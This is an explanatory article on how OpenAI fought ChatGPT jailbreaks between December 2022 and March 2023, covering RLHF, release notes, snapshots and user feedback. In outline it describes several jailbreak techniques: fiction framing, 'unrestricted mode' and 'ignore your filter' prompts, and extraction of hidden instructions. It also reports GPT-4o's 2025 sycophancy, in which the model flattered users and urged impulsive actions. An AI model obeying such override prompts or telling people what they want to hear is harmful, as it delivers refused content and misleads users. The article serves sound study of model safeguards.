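# How OpenAI updated ChatGPT against jailbreaks, December 2022 to March 2023

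## What was ChatGPT at launch, and what could OpenAI change after release?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence company in San Francisco, released on 30 November 2022. It was free, and OpenAI presented it as a "research preview", a trial version meant to gather public feedback. OpenAI had trained it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with crimes. Within days, users found jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Over the next four months, OpenAI released several updated versions of ChatGPT and worked on stopping jailbreaks. The way OpenAI trained the model to refuse partly determines whether this work made jailbreaks scarcer or users simply switched to different ones.

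### How OpenAI trained the model

ChatGPT is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of internet text to predict the next word. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that it built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished this first stage of training early that year. A model at that stage can continue almost any text, but predicting the next word does not teach it to answer a question politely or decline one. It learns to do both through fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on narrower data.

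OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rank higher. It had already used RLHF for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions, and stated that ChatGPT's training differed only slightly, in how it collected the data. The launch post gives the training steps but no quantities. The best guide to those is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

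Training began with demonstrations, which were conversations written by human trainers who played both the user and the assistant, with access to model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and trained the model to imitate the assistant's side. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 prompts, and about 40 contractors did the labelling.

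Next, OpenAI picked chatbot messages at random from conversations with trainers, generated several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

The rankings then served to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, the difference between two scores stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. If r(x, a) is the score of answer a to prompt x, then

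probability that a person prefers a to b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point gap means about a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a three-point gap means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the human rankings as well as possible. The fit can't be perfect because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

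In the last step the chatbot itself goes back into training. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation shifts it towards answers that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find answers that exploit quirks of the reward model, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that the demonstrations had produced:

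reward = r(x, y) − β × log(probability of y now / probability of y before this step)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times more likely loses about 2.3β. The penalty lets the model's behavior change while keeping it from producing text that only the reward model would score highly.

OpenAI repeated the ranking and reinforcement steps several times before launch. Ouyang and colleagues had noted that these steps can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the latest model each time. They also take little computing power. Reinforcement learning for the full-size InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3, the model it was built on. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second.) OpenAI could therefore retrain ChatGPT's behavior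 every few weeks without rebuilding the underlying model.

### Where the refusals came from

According to its paper, InstructGPT in most cases followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the model's greatest limitation, and it resulted from their telling labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training. When explicitly asked for toxic text, the model produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 did. They wrote that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse, but left that for later versions.

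ChatGPT refused some requests at launch, and OpenAI probably intended it to. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of its makers for MIT Technology Review. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company wanted the chatbot to write a refusal message when a user asked for something it was not supposed to do. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said that through training on human preferences the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior". Her remark alone could suggest that nobody intended the refusals, but OpenAI also had written guidelines. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, reported for Fortune that these were dated July 2022, that OpenAI revised them in December after the launch, and that they called for ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content, such as the promotion of hate or violence.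 Only the revised text became public, so it cannot show exactly which instructions the raters had that summer. But OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) gives "do not complete requests for illegal content" as an example of guidance to reviewers.

So "automatically" probably means that nobody programmed a rule. People ranked refusals above compliance for some kinds of request, the reward model learned the pattern, and the chatbot extended it to requests that nobody had ranked. A small amount of data can have a broad effect. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, gave Patel an example in the 2024 podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a car. About 30 examples of the model explaining that it lacked such an ability were enough to correct this, even for abilities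 that the examples never mentioned. Schulman was describing how a model learns to state its own limits, which may be easier than learning to refuse harmful requests, but the mechanism is the same.

Jailbreaks are possible because OpenAI could not foresee every input. It gave reviewers a few categories and some example prompts, and relied on the model to generalise. The model refuses requests that resemble the examples, but may answer the same request when it is worded differently. Four days after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison gave a mild example in *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022). He asked ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, and it declined and suggested talking to a friend or seeking professional help. The game was then to persuade it to answer, and one of his tips was to present the request as brainstorming for the villains of a novel, which would produce much the same information.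 He also noticed that opening with the blunt question made the model significantly harder to trick afterwards, because the earlier messages are part of the text it is continuing.

### Four places for a fix

OpenAI could have tried to stop the novelist's trick by changing the model's weights, its hidden instructions or an external filter, or by acting on the user's account.

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Changing them requires another round of fine-tuning. Agarwal told Heaven that the team added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data for a future model. Fine-tuning is the only one of the four changes that alters what the model has learned. Its effects are also the hardest to confine, because the same weights produce every answer, including the harmless ones. Ouyang and colleagues saw a version of this problem when RLHF lowered InstructGPT's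 scores on several standard language tests, and they had to mix ordinary pre-training text back in to recover most of the loss.

An operator can also place instructions before the conversation, where the user does not see them. Microsoft's Bing Chat, built on OpenAI's technology, used such instructions in February 2023. A user got the chatbot to print them, according to the news report *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack*. Even a short instruction can change a model's output considerably without retraining. When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. OpenAI's launch post does not mention hidden instructions for ChatGPT. Bing Chat's example suggests that ChatGPT may have had them in its first weeks, but no document confirms it.

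OpenAI said at launch that it was using its Moderation API, a classifier that scores text for unwanted content, to warn about or block some unsafe material. It expected the classifier to miss some unsafe material and flag some harmless text. Because the classifier was separate from the model, OpenAI could adjust it without changing the model.

Finally, OpenAI could act against users. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model that followed in March 2023, describes warnings, temporary suspensions and, in severe cases, bans for people who repeatedly submit prompts that violate OpenAI's policies. These penalties don't stop a jailbreak from working, but they make it riskier for users to look for one.

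Users can't easily tell these changes apart, because they see only the result. When a jailbreak that worked on Monday fails on Thursday, a warning label suggests that the filter was involved, and a locked account shows that OpenAI acted on the account. But a refusal in the chatbot's usual voice could come from new weights, new hidden instructions, or both.

A jailbreak may also fail even though OpenAI has changed nothing. OpenAI warned at launch that the model was sensitive to small changes in wording and to repeated attempts at the same prompt. If a jailbreak works on half of all attempts, it will fail three times in a row by chance one time in eight. Ruling out chance takes many attempts with identical wording, each in a fresh conversation, before and after the supposed fix. Attributing a change to the model's weights also requires a frozen copy of each version that an outsider can query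 without the filter or any hidden text. A screenshot of one refusal provides none of this evidence, which is a reason to treat most contemporary reports that OpenAI had "patched" a prompt only as observations about behaviour.

### What OpenAI tested before release

According to a Forbes account quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on more specialised products, then reversed course in November. The Verge (2024) reports that Schulman made the final decision to launch with about two weeks of November left, and that the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to meet the date. Much of the system already existed by then, and Schulman told Heaven that testers had been using earlier versions for a few months. However, Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, recalled to The Verge that only about 10% of the early test group used it every day.

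Leike said that everybody at OpenAI tried to break the model, a practice known as red-teaming, that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users had early access. These tests turned up unwanted outputs. Agarwal said this did not stop the release because GPT-3.5 produced all the same things and had been available to developers for some time, so the risk of releasing ChatGPT as a research preview "felt fine". Schulman worried mainly that the model made things up. He said the company went ahead because its "limited evaluations" showed ChatGPT to be a bit more factual and safer than other models.

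The reasoning is coherent, but it compares one model with another and leaves out who would be using them. Developers had used GPT-3.5 through a programming interface. ChatGPT was a free web page that soon had tens of millions of users, some of whom tried to break it for fun. Agarwal conceded that its popularity had made issues the team already knew about critical. She and Leike both said they had known jailbreaks were possible, and there is little reason to doubt it, but they seem to have misjudged how many people would look for them. These accounts come from interviews given after the launch, in most cases three months after. The launch post credits RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful output but includes no test results. OpenAI was more thorough with GPT-4, for which it had begun recruiting outside experts in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

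### The promise of updates, and two ways it could turn out

OpenAI accepted a known weakness partly because it did not regard the release as final. It described ChatGPT as the latest step in "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing a system with safeguards, learning from how people use it and applying the lessons to the next version. In the launch post, OpenAI said it planned "regular model updates" to address known limitations, and asked users to report bad outputs and mistakes by the filter. It was particularly interested in harm that might arise in ordinary, non-adversarial use, but Agarwal said the worst examples from the first weeks were in large part jailbreaks.

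Leike defended the policy by saying that the real safety problems of such a system are very hard to anticipate before people use it. Schulman argued more broadly to Patel that a steady series of releases, each a little better than the last and with safety improving at the same pace, is less dangerous than a long gap followed by a large jump. The drawback is that failures happen in public, to real users, before anyone fixes them, so whether the approach is worthwhile depends on whether the fixes accumulate.

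With each round of updates, new working jailbreaks could become rarer or harder to create (convergence), or old jailbreaks could fail while new ones keep appearing at the same rate (whack-a-mole).

Leike told Heaven that he was very optimistic about adversarial training, which means training a model on successful attacks paired with the desired responses. He thought it could make much jailbreaking a lot more difficult, but was unsure whether the problem would ever go away entirely. Willison had guessed in the first week that such workarounds could not be fixed at all, since the model only predicts the next word and nobody can teach it an absolute prohibition. That argument goes too far, because training had plainly made the model refuse blunt requests, and Willison granted that getting around the refusals was a game only because OpenAI had taken precautions. His point that jailbreaking was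 easy "the moment you apply human imagination" is harder to answer, because a training set contains only the disguises that somebody has already thought of.

We can't choose between them by seeing that a known jailbreak has stopped working, since both predict it. A better test is how much work the next jailbreak takes: how many attempts, how much skill, and how long and contorted a prompt. The number of jailbreaks posted online is a poor substitute because ChatGPT's audience grew enormously over these months. With enough new people trying, that number could rise even while each jailbreak was getting harder to find.

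## Which updates did OpenAI ship, and what did it say about them?

OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT in the release notes on its help site. It published seven entries between the launch and the end of March 2023, and did not mention jailbreaks or safety in any of them. It mentioned refusals only in the first entry, dated 15 December 2022, which told users that ChatGPT was now "less likely to refuse to answer questions".

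The wording of OpenAI's notes is probably original, although OpenAI appears to have edited at least one old entry. The entry for 12 May 2023 directs users to a web address that ChatGPT adopted later. The first three entries match the text that Windows Central reproduced on 31 January 2023 in *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023). The check for February is looser because it relies on a summary. *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* by Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) summarises the February entries from an archived copy of the notes, and its summary agrees with OpenAI's current page.

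### The seven entries

The last column of the table shows the number of days since OpenAI had last announced a change to ChatGPT's answers, starting from the launch on 30 November. The count does not restart in February, because OpenAI described that month's updates as changes to speed and capacity.

| Date | Stated change to the model | Stated change to the product | Who received it | Days since last announced change in answers |
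|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | Better "general performance"; fewer refusals | Conversation history; trial of a daily message cap | All users for the model; history and cap in stages | 15 |
| 9 January 2023 | Better "across a wide range of topics"; improved factuality | Button to stop an answer midway | All users | 25 |
| 30 January | Improved factuality and mathematics | None | All users | 21 |
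| 9 February | "Turbo", a version optimised for speed, offered beside the default | Menu for choosing a version | Subscribers to the paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, in stages | 10 |
| 13 February | "Updated performance" of the free model to serve more users; Turbo becomes the default for Plus | Plus goes on sale internationally | Free users and Plus subscribers, as stated | 14 |
| 14 March | GPT-4, with better reasoning, handling of complex instructions and creativity | Adjustable cap on GPT-4 use | Plus subscribers only | 43 |
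| 23 March | Experimental models that can use plugins | Web browsing, running code, outside services | People admitted from a waiting list | 9 |

OpenAI announced improvements to ChatGPT's answers for all users three times, all within the first two months. It announced no more in the 60 days between the last of these and the end of March, and on 14 March it said there were "no updates to free accounts". This affects how to read users' reports from that month, because a subscriber who found ChatGPT harder to jailbreak in late March may simply have switched to GPT-4, which free users did not have.

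The February entries are the hardest to classify because OpenAI did not always use "performance" to mean speed. In December it had listed fewer refusals under "general performance". On 13 February it wrote that it had "updated performance" of the free model to serve more users, which sounds like a change of speed. Aiyappa and colleagues wrote that, to their understanding, the February releases were about capacity, speed and the new subscription.

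On 1 March, in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* (2023), OpenAI offered developers gpt-3.5-turbo, which it described as the same model used in ChatGPT. It said "system-wide optimizations" had cut ChatGPT's costs by 90% since December, but did not explain them. They may have included replacing the old model with a cheaper one. If so, the new model needed its own training in what to refuse, and some jailbreaks could have stopped or started working as a side effect of cutting costs.

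OpenAI promised subscribers that it would keep the previous version "for a while". In May it announced that it would retire a "Legacy (GPT-3.5)" model on the 10th, and this was probably the same version. If so, subscribers could try the same prompt on an older and a newer ChatGPT for almost three months. OpenAI didn't say whether it changed the older version during that time.

### What the silence about jailbreaks means

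These updates may have included work on jailbreaks that OpenAI didn't mention. The entries are very short, and two of them are open-ended. The December entry lists fewer refusals "among other improvements", and the January one begins with "more improvements" to the model. Windows Central remarked on how little ChatGPT's change log said. Search Engine Journal, in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023), complained that it was difficult to tell where the 9 January version was supposed to be more accurate. Its writer tried questions that ChatGPT was known to get wrong, such as which of two famous basketball players is taller, and ChatGPT still got them wrong.

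OpenAI's staff were more forthcoming with MIT Technology Review about training on jailbreaks. But in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on 5 March, the magazine wrote only that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT "several times" since November. It did not link the training to any dated version, so its account is not evidence that the 9 January update, for example, closed a particular jailbreak.

Outsiders guessed at what OpenAI had left unexplained. After the December update, The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) said OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the model on feedback from the first two weeks, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced fine-tuning on Twitter early that month. Aiyappa and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been updating the model primarily to curb problematic behaviour by making it more restricted. They may have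 been right about OpenAI's motives, but its public notes don't support them, since the only change they list in how readily ChatGPT refused was to make it less likely to refuse.

Both accounts can be true, because the same round of training can make a model more willing to answer harmless questions and harder to jailbreak. A company has reason to advertise only the first change. Users had complained about refusals, and a list of blocked jailbreaks would have pleased fewer of them and encouraged others to look for workarounds.

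### Version labels, and what testers could do with them

From 15 December, users could see which version of ChatGPT they had. OpenAI told them to look for "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version" at the bottom of the screen, and in January a pop-up announced the "Jan 9 version". Not every user got each version on its named date. Search Engine Journal reported that the January version appeared after a long outage on Tuesday 10 January.

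The label let researchers record which version of ChatGPT had produced an answer, and a few did. In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues (2023) put the same 709 mathematical questions and exercises to the 9 January and 30 January versions and graded every answer from 1 to 5. This directly tested OpenAI's claim that the later version was better at mathematics. The average grade rose from 3.20 to 3.29. If we treat the two sets of grades as independent samples, the difference is less than one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

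Individual answers changed far more than the average did. In a subset of 170 questions, the two versions earned a grade of 4 about equally often, but fewer than half of those grades were for the same questions. Some of this change must be chance, because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts and the comparison used one answer per question. The rest would be a side effect of retraining, so if a prompt worked on 29 January and failed on 31 January, its failure is poor evidence that OpenAI had targeted it.

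Aiyappa and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT on stance detection, which means deciding whether a tweet is for or against something. Earlier researchers had reported that ChatGPT averaged 68.7 out of 100 in December on a standard set of tweets about three topics. The 30 January version scored 81.2, and the version Plus subscribers had on 13 February scored 74.8. OpenAI presented the latter update as a speed improvement, so a drop of about six points would be a sizeable change in behaviour.

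The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Aiyappa and colleagues pointed out. They entered the tweets into the January version by hand, many in one conversation, at a limit of about 40 an hour, and noticed that its answers got shorter as they neared the limit. For the February version, they used an unofficial program that opened a new conversation for each tweet. They also had to assume which version had produced the December scores. One explanation they offered for the drop was that OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less toxic had made it more diplomatic, and so less likely to assign a tweet to one side, but they could not check this. When they decided to test the 30 January version on 2,157 more tweets, OpenAI had already withdrawn it.

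Research on politics gives a clearer sign that refusals changed between versions. For *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), the researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires. The 9 January version refused some questions in one of them, a Pew Research Center quiz, so he used the answers from the 15 December version, which had answered them all. OpenAI had announced that the January version was more factual and better on a wide range of topics, but had not mentioned that it might decline questions the earlier version answered. This evidence comes from only one quiz, on political opinions, which OpenAI may have handled differently from requests for something dangerous.

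Rozado's experience also shows that a few tests can easily mislead. He tried four questionnaires on 5 and 6 December and repeated them about two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, he wrote then that "something appears to have changed", because ChatGPT had moved towards the political centre in three of the four. In his published paper, the figure is two of the four. After ChatGPT scored on the left again in the larger set of tests in January, he described the December results as preliminary and based on limited data.

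### Changes between the dated versions

Users reported fixes before OpenAI had announced any update. On 5 December 2022, ten days before the first dated version, a user collected known jailbreaks, tried each one and posted the results as *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*. One jailbreak, which told ChatGPT to switch to a mode without its usual restrictions, had worked on 4 December. A day later ChatGPT replied that it had no other mode, and the user concluded that the jailbreak seemed "patched out". A longer prompt built on the same idea still worked. The user could not reproduce another known jailbreak, which told ChatGPT to disregard its filter, when using it on its own.

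OpenAI could have made such a change overnight, but the post does not show that it did. The user was working from other people's screenshots, which tend to show successes, and tried each method only a few times. The user did count the results for one method, a way of making ChatGPT ignore its earlier instructions. It failed once in six attempts, so a single failure could easily be chance.

The same post has better evidence about how OpenAI might have done it. The user got ChatGPT to print the text that came before the conversation, and two differently worded requests produced identical text, which would be unlikely if the model were inventing an answer. So ChatGPT probably had hidden instructions in its first week, as Bing Chat did in February, and OpenAI could have edited them, or the filter, without giving the model a new date.

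OpenAI's internal versions may not have matched the public ones. Early in 2023, outside developers found a chat model with the date 26 January 2023 in its name, four days before the public update. According to the release note *transitive-bullshit/agentic v4.1.0*, for a software library that briefly relied on this model, OpenAI had quietly given it to the start-up investor Y Combinator and selected partners, and ChatGPT used it "to some extent". OpenAI then disabled it. The developers did not explain how they knew what ChatGPT was running. The model might have been the 30 January version, named for the date OpenAI finished it.

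Testers could not have settled any of this from the label on the screen. Frieder and colleagues noted that the label only linked to the release notes, and that no official document matched the versions on the website to the models available to developers. They recorded the label and the time for every question, but a tester had to trust OpenAI that everything behind one label was the same.

### The first snapshot

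Testers had no snapshot, a dated and frozen copy of the model, until 1 March 2023. Before then, people could reach ChatGPT only through OpenAI's website, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI just opened ChatGPT-API* (2023). On 1 March, OpenAI opened an API, or programming interface, to the model and released gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, whose last four digits are the date. Developers who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo" would get whatever version OpenAI currently recommended, while those who requested "gpt-3.5-turbo-0301" would keep the March version, which OpenAI undertook to support until at least 1 June.

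This was the first public snapshot of ChatGPT's model, released 91 days after the launch. By then OpenAI had already made all three of its announced improvements for free users and had introduced Turbo. Frieder and colleagues thought the two January versions were probably earlier forms of the same model, but OpenAI never released a snapshot of either. Nobody outside the company can now test a December jailbreak on the versions before and after 15 December, 9 January or 30 January.

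OpenAI did not release a second GPT-3.5 snapshot in time to show what changed in March. It had promised a new stable release for April, but the next dated GPT-3.5 snapshot was that of 13 June. The four months therefore contain one snapshot of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4, dated 14 March. These two models differ by more than one round of updates, so comparing them would not show what an update changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) measures changes in both models, but only from March to June. It calls the timing and manner of OpenAI's updates "opaque".

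Researchers could use the API to watch for unannounced changes. For *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day from 5 March. They scored each answer by the share of its words that also occurred in a reference answer. The average score was 0.282 until 23 March and 0.297 from 24 March, a difference of about 17 standard errors. It then hardly changed until 28 June, when it fell to 0.246. OpenAI had scheduled a switch to the June snapshot for 27 June, so the method can detect a real change of model.

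The step on 24 March is harder to explain, because OpenAI had announced nothing for GPT-3.5 that week and the name gpt-3.5-turbo should still have led to the 1 March snapshot. The model's score on a reading-comprehension test also suggests a change, falling from 58% in March to 48% in April. OpenAI may have changed the model, the software that ran it, or a default setting. Tu and colleagues expressly left the cause open. Their tests don't show whether the website changed on the same day. They also don't show whether the model became more likely to refuse, since sharing words with a reference answer is a measure of style and content.

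Developers later argued about whether the snapshots were frozen. In a November 2023 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, one developer claimed that OpenAI had kept training and patching the March snapshot until June. Someone replied that snapshots "really are static" and that any change would be a bug, and asked for evidence to the contrary, which the opening post had not given. Tu and colleagues tested the general model name, not the dated one, so a change in their scores does not prove that the snapshot had changed.

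Outsiders still catch unannounced changes through daily testing of this kind. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 every day for the date its knowledge ended. On six days in September, it usually gave a date seven months later than normal, and it also wrote longer comments and judged differently. The researchers inferred that users had been getting a different model or configuration under the same name. No comparable series exists for ChatGPT's first three months. Tu and colleagues used two older collections of answers for comparison, but each was a single batch, one gathered before 18 January 2023 and the other before 21 February.

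OpenAI shut down gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on 13 September 2024 and the first GPT-4 snapshot on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. Researchers would now need OpenAI's help to run new tests on either snapshot.

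## How did users' feedback and conversations become training data?

In its early release notes, OpenAI credited user feedback for two changes, the stop button and the new default for Plus subscribers, but linked neither to refusals. To trace how jailbreaks entered the training data, we have to rely on other sources, mainly the launch post, a contest's rules, staff interviews and documents from a legal dispute in Italy.

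### How failures reached OpenAI

Users could rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down and add a comment. They used the same interface to send the reports of filter mistakes that OpenAI had invited at launch. Because OpenAI stored conversations, it could in principle look up the exact prompt behind a complaint and everything that came before it, which a screenshot often leaves out.

A contest gave people a reason to write more than a quick comment. The official rules, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), let adult users in most countries enter as often as they liked through the feedback form between 30 November and 31 December 2022. Up to twenty winners would each receive $500 in OpenAI API credits. Three employees would score the entries on three equally weighted criteria: how far they helped OpenAI understand harms in real-world, non-adversarial use, how novel they were, and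 whether they suggested ways to gather feedback from a wider range of people. The first criterion also broke ties. A new jailbreak could score well for novelty but would probably have scored poorly on the first criterion, because jailbreaks are adversarial by definition.

The contest's timetable did not match the updates either. Judging began on 1 January, two weeks after the first announced update, and ended on 31 January, a day after the last of the three improvements that OpenAI announced for all users. OpenAI could have read entries as they arrived, and the rules gave it a permanent licence to use them for its business. It reserved the right to publish winning entries but did not promise to, and it offered the list of winners only to people who asked by email. The rules are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI was looking for in November, but they do not show what it learned.

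In December OpenAI also began letting users in its trial of a daily message cap extend their access by giving feedback on ChatGPT. This probably brought in feedback from people who would not otherwise have given any, and so reduced the share from users who were delighted or angry. But someone who rates an answer only to get more messages has little reason to be careful. OpenAI did not announce how many people were in the trial or what it did with their feedback.

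OpenAI also learned of some failures outside its feedback form. Agarwal told Heaven that in the weeks after launch the team looked at the worst examples people had found, assessed each one and discussed how to fix it. Leike said some of these had gone viral on Twitter, while others came from people who "reach out quietly". Heaven's examples include malware for stealing credit card numbers and a song about God's love for rapist priests.

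Public examples of jailbreaks are a skewed sample, because people share what is funny or shocking, and a user who relies on a jailbreak has good reason to keep it private. OpenAI could find private jailbreaks only by looking for them. Agarwal told MIT Technology Review in February 2023 that the company had searched its whole database for prompts that led to unwanted content. Such a search can find conversations that nobody rated, posted or reported, but it depends on recognising unwanted content. OpenAI had tools for this, such as the Moderation endpoint.

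### From a conversation to a training example

Agarwal told Heaven in March that jailbreaks went into the training and testing data, which links these discoveries to training. She did not say how many were used, for which version, or which channel had supplied the most. Some attacks in the training data may not have come from users, since Heaven reported that OpenAI also had chatbots attack one another.

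OpenAI has not published how it turned users' conversations into training data, but its training method narrows down the possibilities. A successful jailbreak contains a response that ChatGPT should not have given, and training the model to imitate it would make the model easier to jailbreak, so someone has to supply a better response. A trainer working for OpenAI could pair the user's prompt with the refusal ChatGPT should have given and add both to the demonstrations. Alternatively, the model could produce several answers to the same prompt, and a trainer could rank a refusal above the others for the reward model to learn from.

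OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would use their conversations for training and that its AI trainers might review them, according to the FAQ quoted by Penn (2023) in *You Ask, I Answer*. Penn described training to his audience as a cycle in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are added to the original data and the model is rebuilt from it. His description leaves out the trainer's decision about the right answer.

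OpenAI gave a fuller description to the Garante, the Italian data-protection authority, in May 2023. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it trained its models on three main kinds of information: publicly available information on the internet, information licensed from others, and information from users or from trainers it had engaged. It said that it collected users' interactions as they happened, told the outside workers who categorised the data to leave out personal information, and used a Microsoft service to remove more during fine-tuning. OpenAI was answering a regulator that had already acted against it, and it was describing its practice in May, which may have been more careful than in December.

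Agarwal also mentioned testing data. If OpenAI holds some jailbreaks back from training, it can check whether a new version resists attacks it was not trained on. The check is much less informative if the training and testing sets contain the same jailbreak in slightly different words, because the model may have learned to resist only that jailbreak. Agarwal did not explain how the team divided the data between the two sets.

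OpenAI documented each step by which user feedback about factual errors contributed to training. Its GPT-4 report states that it collected real ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, and gathered additional labelled comparisons to train its reward models. A complaint about the free chatbot could therefore influence the model that subscribers received on 14 March. The flags only identified answers for OpenAI to examine, and the reward models learned which answers were better from the labelled comparisons.

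The launch post, the release notes and Heaven's interviews do not describe any case in which a thumbs-down led to a jailbreak fix. It may well have happened, because a user who tricked ChatGPT and then reported it would have given Agarwal's team what it wanted. Proving it would take OpenAI's own records linking a rated conversation to a training example.

### Why a rating is not a label

The missing link is less surprising given that users themselves press the feedback buttons. A user who spends an evening trying to get forbidden instructions out of ChatGPT is pleased when it finally provides them, and users are annoyed by refusals whether or not the refusals are right.

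| What ChatGPT did | Likely rating from the user | What OpenAI would want from training |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a forbidden question after a jailbreak | Thumbs up | Make this answer less likely |
| Refused a harmful request | Thumbs down | Keep refusing |
| Refused a harmless request (over-refusal) | Thumbs down | Make the refusal less likely |
| Gave an answer that the user knew was false | Thumbs down | Make this answer less likely |

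User ratings are useful for correcting factual errors and over-refusals because the user and OpenAI want the same thing. They are misleading for jailbreaks and justified refusals, where the user's wishes conflict with OpenAI's. A thumbs-down on a refusal is the same whether ChatGPT declined to help with a real crime or with writing a crime novel, so someone has to read the request to tell whether the refusal was justified.

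Suppose that OpenAI skipped this reading and simply added the ratings to the reward. Let r be the reward model's score for an answer, u the average rating from users who send similar prompts (+1 for a thumbs up, −1 for a thumbs down), and λ the weight that OpenAI gives to the ratings:

total reward = r + λ × u

Suppose the reward model scores a refusal two points above a harmful answer, which corresponds to about an 88% chance that a human labeller would prefer the refusal. Jailbreakers want the harmful answer, so they rate it +1 and the refusal −1. If user ratings have weight λ, the refusal's overall lead is 2 − 2λ. It still leads by one point when λ is 0.5, but the two answers tie when λ is 1. Above that, training favours the harmful answer, even though OpenAI has not changed the reward model. The numbers are illustrative, but user ratings shift training in this direction whenever most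 of the people who rate answers to a certain kind of prompt want something that OpenAI does not want to provide.

Comments reduced the problem, because a user could write that ChatGPT should have refused. The contest also reduced it, by paying people to report failures they might otherwise have enjoyed and kept to themselves. But a comment helped only if someone read it, so OpenAI was again relying on a reader's judgement.

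### When OpenAI rewarded the thumbs directly

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company made ratings part of the reward in an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

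OpenAI explained that it trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI considered useful in many cases because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As in the example above, adding a second signal can reverse the result that the first would have produced alone, even if no one decides to relax the first.

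It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the shift. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good. People in a small user trial also seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage and side-by-side preferences. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' response more weight and released the version. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured users' approval, and the model had just learned to produce answers that users approve of.

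Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that OpenAI had not promised to stop using such ratings as a reward and use them only to assess models. That change would have removed only one of the incident's two causes, because the other, the misleading trial, was itself an assessment.

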